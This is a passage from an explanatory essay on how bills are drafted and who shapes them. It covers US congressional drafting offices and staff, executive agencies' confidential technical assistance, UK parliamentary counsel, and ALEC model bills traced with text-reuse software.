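Ways and Means stopped holding purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s, when its chairman, Bill Archer, began requiring legislative language beforehand. Outside groups sent in more proposals, and the power to draft spread from one or two dominant lawyers to many people. George Yin found that, over roughly the same period, the committee's staff shrank sharply, partisan staff became a larger share of those working on tax bills, and the Joint Committee's experts spent more time estimating revenue and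 less helping to shape the law.

The older system was not very open, and it depended heavily on Hussey, because members could change the tax code only through him. The account also comes from tax specialists, who have some reason to look back fondly on a time when specialists were in charge. Still, the change in sequence is documented, whether or not Hussey was as good as his admirers remember.

Shobe (2014), in *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Shobe, a former drafter in the House office, uses that experience, interviews and office records to argue that Congress has become far better at writing statutes over forty years. Small drafting offices with a narrow remit grew until their lawyers took part in virtually every legislative project. These lawyers can consult the Congressional Research Service, which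 employs more than 600 specialists and has a division of lawyers who research statutory and constitutional questions. In Shobe's view, modern statutes are precise and detailed because experts research and write them.

The two accounts mostly describe different skills. Legislative counsel, whose numbers have grown, make sure that a sentence does what its sponsor intends. Committee staff, whose numbers have fallen by about 40% since 1980 according to testimony by Noveck (2025), do more to work out what the sponsor should be deciding. Congress can therefore produce better-drafted text than it did in Hussey's day while its members consciously make fewer of the choices in it. Precision may even make this worse, since a statute "replete with complex definitions and exceptions", as Shobe puts it, contains more choices that members could overlook.

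### The load on the drafting lawyers

Counsel can ask Hale's assistant about grants and tax credits only if they have time. In the 2023–24 Congress, the House office prepared about 760 bills and amendments per attorney, or three every two working days, based on the 68 attorneys on its staff in 2024. Many must have been short or revisions of earlier drafts, but a large bill can take weeks. The office prepared 46% more amendments than it had in the 2015–16 Congress.

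Burke testified in April 2025 that requests had risen 72%, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the same period of the new one. When Burke testified again in March 2026, the increase over the first thirteen months was only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to The Next Web. Over the eleven months after the first 60 days, the office received about 6% fewer requests than it had in the previous Congress, so members seem mainly to have sent their requests in earlier. These counts don't measure the work in each request, and Burke warned in 2026 that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review.

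The average experience of the office's attorneys has also fallen, from 15.5 years of service in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. The office hired heavily in between, so the average fell even as total experience rose from roughly 730 attorney-years to 880. The loss was among the longest-serving attorneys, with the share who had served thirty years or more falling from nearly a fifth in 2018 to 9% in 2025. Over half now have less than ten years' service, a share that had reached 58% of 78 attorneys by the 2026 testimony.

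New lawyers do not relieve the pressure at once. In 2007 the office took about ten months to recruit a lawyer, who then served an eighteen-month apprenticeship, according to Roll Call's *More Bills, More Lawyers for Leg. Offices* (2007). Burke describes a "training bottleneck" in which the experts who have to train a newcomer in, say, health finance are the same people who are behind on health finance bills. To get round it, the office rehired four of its former attorneys among the eleven it was hiring in the 2025 financial year.

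These are budget requests, which is a reason for some caution. Burke's predecessor Pope Barrow told Congress in 2007 that the office was "currently understaffed", when it had far fewer bills to draft than it does today. Barrow also cautioned that the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the work, since many simply repeat old ones. The most telling part of the 2025 testimony is Burke's statement that excessive workload limits the collaborative sessions in which attorneys and aides draft together, and the teaching that lets an aide tell a member whether a text will do what she wants. Burke thinks the need for that teaching is especially great because staff turnover is high. A rushed attorney can still produce a tidy bill from six bullet points, but without the phone call about buses on order.

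The "formatting only" track drops the conversation at the client's request. Burke defends it as triage, since legislative proposals serve many legitimate purposes and the lawyers can give the hours they save to clients who want a full review. This is sensible for a bill whose sponsor only wants to make a statement, because nobody will apply the wording to a school district. The risk comes if a committee or party leader in a hurry later copies the text into a bill that is going to pass. The neat layout will hide the fact that no lawyer in the office has examined what the text does. Committee staff could send it back for a full review if they notice that it needs one.

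### Whose aims staff carry out

In *Unelected Representatives* (1980), the political scientist Michael Malbin gave the classic warning about congressional staff, after a decade in which Congress had hired thousands more of them. He worried less about disloyal aides than about ambitious ones, who built their reputations by finding causes that would make their bosses better known. Extra staff therefore created extra bills and hearings, which left members as busy as before. Aides also took over the negotiations that members had once conducted with one another. A senator whose aide settles a clause with another senator's aide may get the clause she would have wanted but never hear the argument that might have changed her mind.

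That complaint is hard to fit into a test of who got their way. An entrepreneurial aide who brings Hale the school-bus idea greatly influences the law, but if Hale could have rejected or changed the idea, her authority over the bill was real. Malbin is concerned with where her wishes come from, and whether a legislature still deliberates when its members deal with each other mostly through intermediaries.

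Aides can also mislead a member unintentionally by misjudging her constituents' views. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested this in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). In 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides in members' personal offices. About a hundred gave usable answers, roughly one in ten of those approached. Each aide estimated how many people in the member's state or district supported particular policies, such as limits on carbon emissions and background checks for gun buyers. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates based on large opinion surveys.

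The aides were often badly wrong. More than nine in ten underestimated support for background checks, including most of the Democrats. Aides tended to think that constituents agreed with them, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of local opinion. A loyal aide who is mistaken in this way will tell Hale in good faith that her district would hate a seat-belt mandate, and she will drop the idea without anyone having disobeyed her.

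The exact percentages deserve little weight because so few aides responded, and those who did may differ from those who did not. The results also cannot show that staff misjudge public opinion more than members do. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed candidates and legislators in the American states and found that politicians also overestimate how conservative their constituents are, so replacing the aide's judgement with the member's own might change very little.

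In a 2020 study of the House, Jesse Crosson, Geoffrey Lorenz, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman linked more experienced legislative staff to greater success in moving members' bills towards enactment. This fits the view that aides serve the member's own purposes. It fits equally well with a capable aide getting many of his own ideas enacted under the member's name, because the study measured how far bills advanced, not whose ideas they were.

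Staff who change jobs offer a better test, because the same aide works for different members. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan used such moves in a 2017 study of the House. Members who had exchanged important staff from one Congress to the next were more alike in their legislative effectiveness and voting than otherwise expected. This suggests that aides bring something of their own to a new office, since aides who merely carried out orders should have produced different results for a new boss. Part of what they bring may be ordinary competence, such as knowing whom to call in the drafting office, but skill alone does not obviously explain the similarity in votes. Hiring might explain it, because members are likely to choose a legislative director who has worked for somebody they agree with.

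## Bills drafted by governments and agencies

Hale's aides and the drafting attorneys work for Congress, but the officials who know most about school buses work for the President, in the Department of Transportation. They would have to write the detailed rules if her bill became law. Congress has asked executive branch officials to draft bills since the nineteenth century, when it had the Treasury write the law that created the Department of the Interior (Walker 2016, *Legislating in the Shadows*).

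American agencies influence bills by two methods. They can send Congress their own bills, which the White House must approve first, or they can help congressional staff with theirs, usually without the White House knowing. Parliamentary governments have less need for the second method because their own lawyers write nearly every bill that passes.

### Proposals that the White House clears

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to clear any bill that an agency wants to propose. Presidents have used some form of central clearance since the 1930s, according to Rudalevige (2023). The current rules are in Circular A-19, which OMB (1979) last revised under President Carter. Vought (2025) reminded agencies of the rules in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, soon after he returned as OMB director.

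If the Department of Transportation wanted a school-bus bill, it would send OMB the text and an explanation of each section. OMB would circulate them to every interested agency, such as the Department of Education. Any of them could suggest changes or write a complete substitute. Staff settle most disagreements among themselves, which can take from a few days to several months. If a bill conflicts with the administration's objectives, OMB withholds clearance and the department is not allowed to send it to Congress.

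Agencies also need clearance for their opinions on bills they didn't draft. The 1979 circular lets an agency that disagrees with OMB keep its own view in a report to Congress, as long as it includes OMB's advice. Vought's memo puts more weight on unity and describes a process that ensures letters and testimony match the administration's policy. Either way, a member of Congress who receives a cleared bill knows whose aims it serves, because it comes with an official letter from the agency.

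### One request for technical help

Under Circular A-19, an agency does not need OMB clearance for a bill it prepares as a "drafting service" for a committee or member. The agency has to state that its help does not commit it or the administration to a position, and it is supposed to tell OMB about the request. Officials told Walker that agencies generally don't report these requests and that OMB doesn't ask about them.

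Suppose Hale's assistant has a draft of the seat-belt bill and wants the department's comments. He writes to its legislative affairs office, which political appointees usually run. Agencies get most such requests before the bill is introduced, and often before the member has seen the text. The assistant expects the department to keep the request secret, and most agencies will not tell even the committee's staff that they have helped a member's office.

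The legislative affairs office forwards the draft to the engineers who work on bus safety and to the department's own legislative lawyers. The engineers might write that three years is too short to test new seats, or point out the loophole in the definition of "new school bus". If two offices disagree, legislative affairs has to get them to agree on one answer. The department's general counsel usually approves the answer, and the assistant receives a memo, a marked-up copy of his draft or a phone call. Some agencies also send a copy of existing law that shows what the bill would add and delete. ACUS recommends this because congressional staff may not know the statutes they are changing.

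*Reading the TA leaves* (Patarino, Apter and colleagues, 2026) cites people involved in the process as saying that an agency normally takes between three weeks and three months to reply to a request, though it can reply in days if it has to. Agencies usually answer committee staff first, because a request from them suggests that the bill may advance.

The department's engineers send their comments to Hale's assistant, who asked for them. If he exempted existing models by mistake, he can now correct the bill. But if he did it on purpose, the engineers have told him what he already knew, and nobody has told Hale. She could ask to see the comments, but only if she knew he had requested them.

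The line between technical and policy advice is hard to draw, and one official called it "a smell test". All the agencies that Walker surveyed agreed, at least somewhat, that congressional staff often really want to know the agency's position on the bill. Some staff want to tell their boss that the agency has approved the bill. An official quoted in Walker's article said that formal policy advice has to be cleared at several levels, so "I pick up the phone".

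### How often agencies take part

Walker, a law professor, studied this process for ACUS. He spent more than sixty hours interviewing officials at about twenty departments and independent agencies. Ten of the agencies took part on the record, including the Departments of Agriculture, Labor and Homeland Security and the Federal Reserve, and the participating agencies then answered an anonymous forty-question survey. Officials said they responded to nearly every request from either party. They also said they gave technical help on nearly all enacted bills that directly affected their agency, and on far more bills than they proposed themselves.

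Scholars often quote a figure from an earlier survey by Walker of federal officials who draft regulations. In it, 78% said their agency always or often had a technical role in drafting the statutes it administers, and 59% said it always or often had a role in the policy of those statutes. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Empirical Realities of Agency Interpretive Practice*, 128 officials responded, 31% of those approached. Most were describing their colleagues' work, since only 29% said they themselves always or often took part in technical drafting. Walker thinks the survey therefore understates agency involvement, but some respondents may have been guessing.

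For *Agencies as Legislators*, Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff who work on legislation. About two-thirds said their agency had at least some role in every law enacted in its field. Agencies can also influence legislation by lending staff to congressional committees while continuing to pay their salaries. They lent more than 200 in the Congress of 2013–14.

### Writing the limits of one's own power

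An agency that helps write a statute helps decide how much the statute will allow it to do. Walker's interviewees often said they tried to preserve their agency's "flexibility". A few said one way to do this was to make sure bills were drafted broadly, though none of the interviewees admitted to seeking ambiguity.

A school-bus bill that requires seat belts within three years binds the department to that deadline, while one that requires them "as soon as the Secretary finds practicable" lets it take ten years. An official who sincerely thinks three years is too short might suggest the second wording as a technical improvement, and Hale's assistant might accept it as one. Hale's bill would still require belts on new buses, but the department would decide when.

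When Walker wrote, judges applied *Chevron* deference, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. An agency could therefore help to leave a clause vague and later choose what it meant. Walker suggested that judges should defer less readily, which would reduce this temptation without discouraging staff from asking agencies for help. The Supreme Court went further in June 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Vague wording is now less useful to agencies, but wording that openly leaves a decision to the Secretary still gives the department discretion.

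Several scholars suggested to Walker that courts should read any unclear clause against the agency that wrote it, as they do with insurance companies. He rejects this because a court can seldom find out which words came from the agency, and because penalising agencies for their drafting would encourage more secrecy. Congress also chose to enact the words, whoever wrote them.

Brudney, who was counsel to the Senate's labour subcommittee from 1985 to 1992, replied to Walker from the congressional side. In *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations*, Brudney (2017) lists seven major bills he worked on, five of which became law. As far as he knows, their drafters had no technical help from agencies. He worked for Democrats while Republicans ran the executive branch, and he says that staff do not usually ask the other party's officials for help with drafting. He consulted Senate lawyers, unions, companies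 and civil rights groups instead. He suspects that people in each branch overstate their own role in lawmaking.

Brudney's examples come from one committee, thirty years ago, on subjects that divided the parties sharply. He also acknowledges that Republican staff may have had agency advice on one or two of the bills. But the examples show that Congress can write important laws without the agencies' help. An agency cannot put a clause into a bill by itself. Someone in Congress has to ask for its advice, or at least accept it, and can always ignore it.

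That protects Hale only to the extent that her assistant can tell good advice from self-interested advice. Brudney had practised law for four years before he joined the Senate staff. Aides in members' personal offices now stay for an average of only three years, according to Patarino and colleagues, and Walker's interviewees complained of staff who did not know the existing law. An aide who knows less needs the agency's advice more and is less able to judge it.

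The available figures do not show how much agencies change bills. Of the staff Shobe interviewed, 96% said that Congress always or often accepts their technical comments. Brudney objects that "accepted" is vague. If the department corrects ten cross-references and proposes a looser deadline, and the assistant takes only the corrections, the department may truthfully report that he accepted its comments. Walker did not examine the content of agencies' replies, because Congress expects them to stay confidential. The best evidence would be the drafts before and after the agency saw them, along with the member's instructions.

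Some officials help with bills they oppose. One told Shobe that if such a bill passes, "it is better that we have input than not", but another said the department will not help fix a bill it hates. Agencies have reasons to help, because the committees that ask also oversee their work, and the requests give them early warning of what Congress is planning.

Walker and Brudney both oppose sending this advice through OMB for clearance. They expect that congressional staff would stop asking for it if the White House could read their drafts, particularly when the other party holds the presidency. Keeping the advice confidential prevents the President from controlling Congress's access to expertise, but it also hides the agency's contribution from most members.

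### Separating advice from preference

Patarino and colleagues, writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, found the process just as loosely defined in 2026. They surveyed current and former federal employees, interviewed 15 people who had taken part and convened a working group of former staff from both branches. The interviewees described the process differently and sometimes contradicted one another on its basic rules. The study was small, and they intended it to start a conversation.

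They distinguish three kinds of feedback that agencies tend to mix together. On Hale's bill, policy feedback would address whether the text requires belts on the buses she has in mind, implementation feedback whether the department has enough engineers to write the standard in time, and political feedback whether the administration likes the idea. An aide who receives all three in one memo may mistake a political objection for an engineering one.

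Some agencies have found simple remedies. One marks legal comments in purple and policy comments in red. Another attaches a cover sheet that states the bill's goal as the agency understands it and explains the agency's comments in that light. The cover sheet would be especially useful to Hale, because if the goal were listed as "to require belts on models first sold after enactment", she could see from that line that the draft did not match her instructions. Patarino and colleagues also suggest taking some questions to people with less at stake, such as former agency staff or Congress's own research and audit bodies.

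Agencies seem to vary in how much they write themselves. Patarino and colleagues report that agency staff generally do not edit a draft line by line unless Congress clearly asks them to, whereas four in five of the agencies in Walker's study said they usually or often returned a marked-up text. OMB may also see more than Walker's account suggests, because an agency may bring it in to coordinate when a bill affects several agencies. This often adds weeks, so agencies are reluctant to do it.

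### The government's drafters in Britain

In a parliamentary system, the government normally depends on a majority in parliament, so the same party leaders can direct both the drafting of a bill and most of the votes on it. In the United Kingdom, a specialist office called the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel drafts government bills. The Treasury set it up in 1869, and despite its name it works for the government. Officials in a department develop a policy, the department's lawyers turn it into written instructions, and parliamentary counsel draft the bill, sending back questions when the instructions are unclear. Ministers approve the bill before they introduce it. Counsel also draft the government's amendments.

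This resembles what the House drafting office does for Hale, except that the client is a minister. If Hale were an ordinary member of the House of Commons, she would normally first see a school-bus bill when the government published it, with the definitions and dates already written. Members can introduce their own bills, but few pass, and those that do usually have the government's support.

A British government with a secure Commons majority gets nearly all of its bills enacted, but it may still have to change what is in them. Many people call Parliament a rubber stamp, and Brudney writes that a parliamentary government can be "virtually assured" that its text will pass as proposed, but a high passage rate doesn't establish either claim.

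### Testing the rubber stamp

In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues followed twelve government bills through both houses between 2005 and 2012, under a Labour government and then a Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition. All twelve became law. The researchers coded all 4,361 proposed amendments and interviewed more than 120 ministers, members, officials and lobbyists.

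A simple count of amendments makes Parliament look powerless. Ministers proposed 886, and Parliament agreed to 839 of them, or 95%. Everyone else proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of those but later reversed 99, which left 26.

Most of the ministers' amendments, however, were minor. Russell and colleagues judged that 69% had little policy substance, because they corrected or clarified the text or followed from some other change. Of the remaining 31%, 60% followed pressure from members outside the government, such as an earlier amendment, a committee's recommendation or a point in debate. So about 19% of government amendments, or roughly 160 across the twelve bills, changed policy and took up something that members had asked for.

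Members seldom get their own wording into the bill. Typically a member proposes an amendment, the minister promises to think about it, and the member withdraws it. At a later stage the minister introduces a version drafted by the government's lawyers. This gives ministers time to consult other departments and get the drafting right, and it denies the opposition a clear victory. Anyone who counted only whose text passed would credit the government with a change the member proposed.

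To trace where changes began, the researchers grouped amendments with the same aim into 2,050 "strands". People outside the government started 294 (62%) of the 476 strands that contributed to a change in a bill. The government resolved 70 strands at once when it deleted from the Public Bodies Bill a list of 150 organisations that it had wanted the power to abolish. Without those 70, the share is still 55%.

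Several of the changes were large. The government planned to exempt some premises from its ban on smoking in public places, but the Commons health committee called for a complete ban, ministers allowed a free vote, and members voted overwhelmingly for the complete ban. Two Labour committee chairs began a campaign to extend a new corporate manslaughter law to deaths in custody, and an alliance in the House of Lords took up the campaign and won.

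These figures have limits. A minister might have made an amendment anyway, even if it followed a complaint, and a count of strands gives a small concession the same weight as the smoking ban. The twelve bills were chosen for variety but cannot represent all legislation. The 1,574 failed strands are also a poor measure of weakness, since opposition members freely admitted that they proposed many amendments to extract information or embarrass ministers.

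The results also depend on the House of Lords, where no party has had a majority since 1999. Of 139 opposition strands that contributed to a change, 105 involved the Lords. The opposition alone can rarely win a Commons vote against a majority government, so a parliament with one chamber and a disciplined majority might have much less effect on the text. Cross-party support helped too. In 2005–10, 20% of strands with such support contributed to a change, compared with 7% of those backed by one party.

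### What drafters leave out

Members can also shape a bill before they see it. A minister who expects members to reject a clause may tell the drafters to leave it out, an influence political scientists call "anticipated reaction". One former minister told Russell and colleagues that "your own backbenchers are the ones you worry about the most". Since the late 1990s, departments have had to write a parliamentary "handling strategy" before introducing a bill. The strategy sets out where members are likely to object and how ministers will respond, and a cabinet committee has to approve it.

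Members can push the government to introduce a bill as well as to drop one. Labour members spent years pressing for a corporate manslaughter law. *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017) quotes a source close to Tony Blair, then prime minister, as saying that Blair "didn't want corporate manslaughter legislation, for a variety of reasons". The government introduced the bill anyway, and it became law in 2007.

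This kind of influence is hard to measure because the record doesn't show clauses that nobody wrote. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, and ministers and members may both want to believe that members have influence. A low rate of rebellion is as ambiguous as a legislator never overruling her staff.

Members may also gain very little when those who control a bill anticipate their reaction. The chair in the take-it-or-leave-it example anticipated Hale's reaction and still got a law much closer to the chair's wishes than to hers. Members get more when they can amend the bill or make its passage slow and embarrassing, because a minister then has more to fear than defeat.

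Ministers may have had less to fear since the study ended. According to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022), the number of bills had stayed fairly constant for three decades while the Commons spent less and less time on them. Governments were also introducing bills before they had settled the policy, and more often making substantial amendments at late stages. Some of these amendments may be concessions, but others present members with new policy when little time is left to examine it. A department that expects little scrutiny has less reason to ask its drafters what members would refuse.

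## Model bills supplied by ALEC and other outside groups

Many people who write bills hold no public office. Some supply ready-made model bills, which are especially useful in American states, where many legislators work part-time with little or no staff.

Conservative activists founded the best-known supplier, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators. Its members include nearly a third of the country's state legislators, most of them Republicans, as well as companies and conservative think tanks. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, reported that legislators paid $50 a year and companies between $7,000 and $25,000. Companies financed most of ALEC's work.

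### How ALEC makes a model bill

ALEC sorts its members into task forces by subject, each with a legislator and a private-sector member as co-chairs. In 2012, a Georgia state representative led the education task force with a co-founder of Connections Academy, which ran online classes in many states (Education Week, 2012). Hertel-Fernandez notes that online education companies drafted ALEC bills requiring pupils to take some courses online to graduate.

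Members receive the proposed texts about five weeks before a meeting. In *35 Day Mailing*, a leaked memo, Kjose (2011) sent ALEC's civil justice task force its papers for a meeting in Cincinnati. One proposal, the Phantom Damages Elimination Act, would have based an injured person's damages on the amount actually paid for medical care, which is often lower than the list price. Victor Schwartz, a partner in a law firm that defends companies, chaired the task force with an Ohio senator and was to lead the discussion. Another lawyer from his firm was to present the day's other proposal. ALEC offered the task force's legislators two nights in the conference hotel and up to $350 for travel.

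According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, a proposed model bill needs a legislator as its sponsor and must then win separate votes among the legislators and the private-sector members. If it wins both, it goes to ALEC's board for approval. ALEC's minutes of a 2010 telecommunications meeting show one bill passing both votes without opposition, after a legislator proposed an amendment and withdrew it.

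Suppose Hale had begun her career in a state legislature and belonged to a task force of 20 legislators and 10 companies. She proposes a model bill requiring seat belts on school buses. The legislators approve it by 15 to 5, but the companies reject it by 7 to 3, so it fails even though 18 of the 30 members support it. Another member proposes a bill protecting bus manufacturers from lawsuits over missing belts. The legislators approve that bill by 11 to 9 and the companies approve it unanimously, so it goes to the board with 21 votes.

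In *Transparency and Public Engagement* (2013, updated October 2026), ALEC stresses that only elected officials can introduce a proposal and that its board consists entirely of elected officials. Critics point to the companies' vote. The New York Times, quoted by Hertel-Fernandez, found from meeting minutes that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, because companies cannot make ALEC adopt a bill that its legislators oppose but can stop it adopting one they want. Companies also do much of the writing. ALEC's policy director said that most of its bills came from outside sources, companies and lawyers, including legislatures' own counsel.

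Hale could still introduce her rejected seat-belt bill at home, but she would have to find someone to draft it and would not have ALEC's briefings or witnesses to help her pass it. By voting, the companies therefore decide which bills are easy for a legislator to pursue, and a legislator with no staff may seldom pursue any others.

ALEC often gives a legislator several model bills to choose from. *Whose Bills?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2016) gives the example of a set of models on union funding. The mildest requires members to sign a form before their dues can go to political spending, another bans payroll deductions for politics, and the strongest ends workers' contributions altogether. A legislator who picks the mildest has made a real decision, but every option makes it harder for unions to collect money.

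### From the model to the statute book

Oregon state representative Gene Whisnant's only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week during sessions. He decided to pursue budget reform after attending several ALEC meetings. According to Hertel-Fernandez, he hosted a briefing at which ALEC staff from Washington spoke to about 50 legislators, aides and business leaders. He then introduced ALEC's model bills under his own name, and the legislature enacted several of their provisions.

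A state's drafting office may change a model bill very little. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of model bills. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office told them that it frequently copies directly from models, and that the legislator decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office emailed the legislature's lawyers the Campus Free Speech Act, a model bill by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". As with the US House office's formatting track, a bill from the official drafting office may be worded entirely by the lobby group.

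The group that wrote a bill may also supply the people who explain it. In 2017 a Colorado senator, Jerry Sonnenberg, introduced a version of ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act. The bill required people with asbestos-related cancer to claim from compensation trusts before they could sue a company. Those claims can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Despite its title, the bill did not tell anyone which products contained asbestos. Sonnenberg said that he had not written it and relied on "my experts" to explain it at the hearing. One of them, Mark Behrens, was co-chairman of ALEC's civil justice task force and a paid consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute. Behrens had testified for the model bill in at least 13 states. Sonnenberg told USA Today that he had not known about the Chamber of Commerce connection.

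This makes a model bill harder to check than one from an aide. If Hale doubts her assistant's summary, she can call the drafting attorney, who has no stake in the policy. Sonnenberg got both his bill and the expert account of it from the same side. But a Democrat on the committee questioned Behrens about the bill's technical language and voted against it, and Colorado's legislators rejected the bill in 2017 and again in 2018.

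### Other groups that write model laws

Groups on the left also write model bills. Joel Rogers, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, founded one called ALICE in 2012, which later became the State Innovation Exchange. Hertel-Fernandez found that it offered legislators a library of bills but did not enrol them as members, and that it had far less money than ALEC for conferences. He told the Center for Public Integrity that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and meets them every year, and that progressive groups had not invested in such relationships.

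Trade associations and charities write model bills on single issues. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes one from an association of car dealers' groups that would let dealers sell used cars under a safety recall if they disclosed the recall somewhere in the paperwork. By the time a reporter traced it, legislators had introduced versions in 11 states and two states had adopted it. The American Heart Association has helped legislators with bills to tax sugary drinks.

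The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, broke down the 10,163 copied bills that USA Today and the Arizona Republic found. Industry groups had written 42% of the originals, conservative groups 40% and liberal groups 16%. These shares depend on which model bills the reporters could find and on how they classified groups that were both conservative and friendly to industry.

The Uniform Law Commission is a much older supplier and openly acknowledges writing its model laws. State governments have appointed the lawyers who serve on it since 1892. Its committees draft laws on subjects where differences between states cause trouble, such as commercial contracts and organ donation. The full Commission debates each draft line by line at two or more annual meetings, and a majority of the states present, and at least 20, must approve it. The Commission publishes the text with section-by-section comments. A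 state that enacts a model law often keeps the word "Uniform" in the title and tells its courts to interpret the law consistently with other states. The Commission's best-known work, the Uniform Commercial Code, written with the American Law Institute, is in force at least in part in every state.

A member voting on a uniform act may understand it no better than one voting on an ALEC bill, but she knows who wrote it and can look up what each section is supposed to do. So can anyone who wants to warn her about it. ALEC now publishes the models it has adopted, which it used to keep largely among its members. But a state bill that copies one usually does not mention ALEC, so other members have to suspect a connection before they can look for it.

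### How software detects copying

Researchers find unacknowledged copying by measuring text reuse, the wording that two documents share. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) measured it in about 500,000 state bills, using a method that biologists devised to compare genetic sequences. The software lines up two texts word by word, adds points for each matching word, deducts points for each mismatch or gap, and reports the highest-scoring stretch. Because a mismatch lowers the score but doesn't end the comparison, the software can recognise a copied passage in which someone has changed a few words.

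Suppose a model bill reads "A school district shall not operate a new school bus without seat belts", and a state bill reads "No school district shall operate a new school bus without approved seat belts". Each match adds two points to the score, and each mismatch or gap subtracts one.

| | Left out | Match | Gap | Match | Gap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | A | school district shall | not | operate a new school bus without | | seat belts |
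| State bill | No | school district shall | | operate a new school bus without | approved | seat belts |
| Points | | 6 | −1 | 12 | −1 | 4 |

The total is 20. Without gaps, the best match would be the six words in the middle, which score 12.

A high score can be a false positive. Suppose two unrelated bills, one on school buses and one on fishing licences, both contain the sentence "If any provision of this act is held invalid, the remaining provisions are not affected". All fifteen words match, so the pair scores 30, more than the seat-belt pair, in which one sponsor did copy the other text. Such boilerplate is common in legislation. To correct for it, Linder and colleagues compare each matched passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and reduce its score if its vocabulary is common among them. If the invalidity clause loses 80% of its score and the seat-belt clause 10%, the scores become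 6 and 18. A threshold of 10 would then flag only the seat-belt bill.

Rewording produces false negatives. A sponsor might take the same model and write "Every bus that a school district buys must carry a belt at each seat". The policy is nearly the same, but the best match is "a school district", which scores 6 before any reduction, so the software would miss the bill. Lowering the threshold to catch it would also make the software flag the fishing bill again.

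Even a correct match is weak evidence about a sponsor's control of the policy, because a sponsor can change the policy substantially while barely changing the score. In the seat-belt example, the word "approved" lowered the state bill's score by only one point, yet it might give the education department the power to decide which belts qualify.

A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, requires any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. ALEC publishes a model bill with the same title and much the same central clause, and legislators in other states have since introduced their own versions. Their sponsors could have taken the wording from ALEC's website or from Montana's statute. ALEC says it develops its models partly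 from existing state policy, so it can also take wording from a state.

Linder and colleagues tested their similarity scores on 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped by subject. Pairs that scored above 100 were usually in the same group, but most pairs in the same group scored lower. A threshold high enough to make each match credible will therefore miss many bills with similar policies. Overall, their method did slightly better than a simple comparison of vocabulary.

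### How many bills copy a model

*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, gives the most thorough count of state bills derived from ALEC's proposals. They collected nearly 1,000 of the proposals, many of them leaked, and compared them with state bills from 1995 to 2013. Their software looked for shared strings of two or three words, ignoring differences in word endings such as "bus" and "buses". They also trained it to distinguish ALEC's language from that of 312 model bills from groups on the left. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from ALEC's proposals.

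USA Today and the Arizona Republic searched nearly a million bills, mostly from 2010 to 2018, for copies of more than 2,100 model bills by many groups. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the newspapers' software compared a bill with a model only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", and at least one string of six words. It then gave the pair up to 100 points, depending on the number and length of shared passages. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found at least 10,000, of which more than 2,100 had become law.

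Two smaller counts come from ALEC itself and from Molly Jackman's *ALEC's Influence over Lawmaking in State Legislatures* (Brookings, 2013), which is based on a search for 169 of ALEC's model bills.

| Count | Models | Years | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Nearly 1,000, all ALEC's | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and Arizona Republic | Over 2,100, many groups | 2010–18 | At least 10,000 | Over 2,100 | About 21% |
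| Jackman | 169, all ALEC's | 2011–12 | 132 | 12 | 9% |
| ALEC | Its own | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |

The two large totals are close by coincidence. One covers a single organisation over nineteen years, and the other covers many organisations over about eight. They cannot be added together, because both include ALEC bills from 2010 to 2013. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also counted bills that shared a model's underlying concepts as copies, whereas the newspapers counted only bills with long passages of identical text. The newspapers estimated that another 10,000 bills below their cut-off were probably copies too, so a lower cut-off would have roughly doubled their figure.

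The enactment rates also have problems. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's 15% is probably too low, because the texts of enacted laws were unavailable for eight states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia. A bill that legislators rewrote heavily before passing it may also have counted as introduced but not as enacted. ALEC's own figures depend on which laws it chose to attribute to its models. ALEC (2013) credited a single model on internet phone calls with laws in 29 states.

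By Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's estimates, ALEC's bills made up about 0.8% of all state bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted, so they became law about as often as other bills, or slightly less often. Jackman concluded that ALEC's bills did unusually well, but she compared the 9% that passed in her count with the less than 2% of bills that passed in Congress, and state legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does.

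The 10,000 copied bills the newspapers found were also only about 1% of the bills they searched, far too few to support the impression that lobby groups write most state laws. Copies may matter more than their number suggests, though, since many bills name bridges or correct old statutes. Nearly half of the ALEC-derived bills that legislators introduced concerned health care or education, and only 3.5% were the gun and voting bills that made ALEC notorious.

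### Which legislators rely on ALEC's bills

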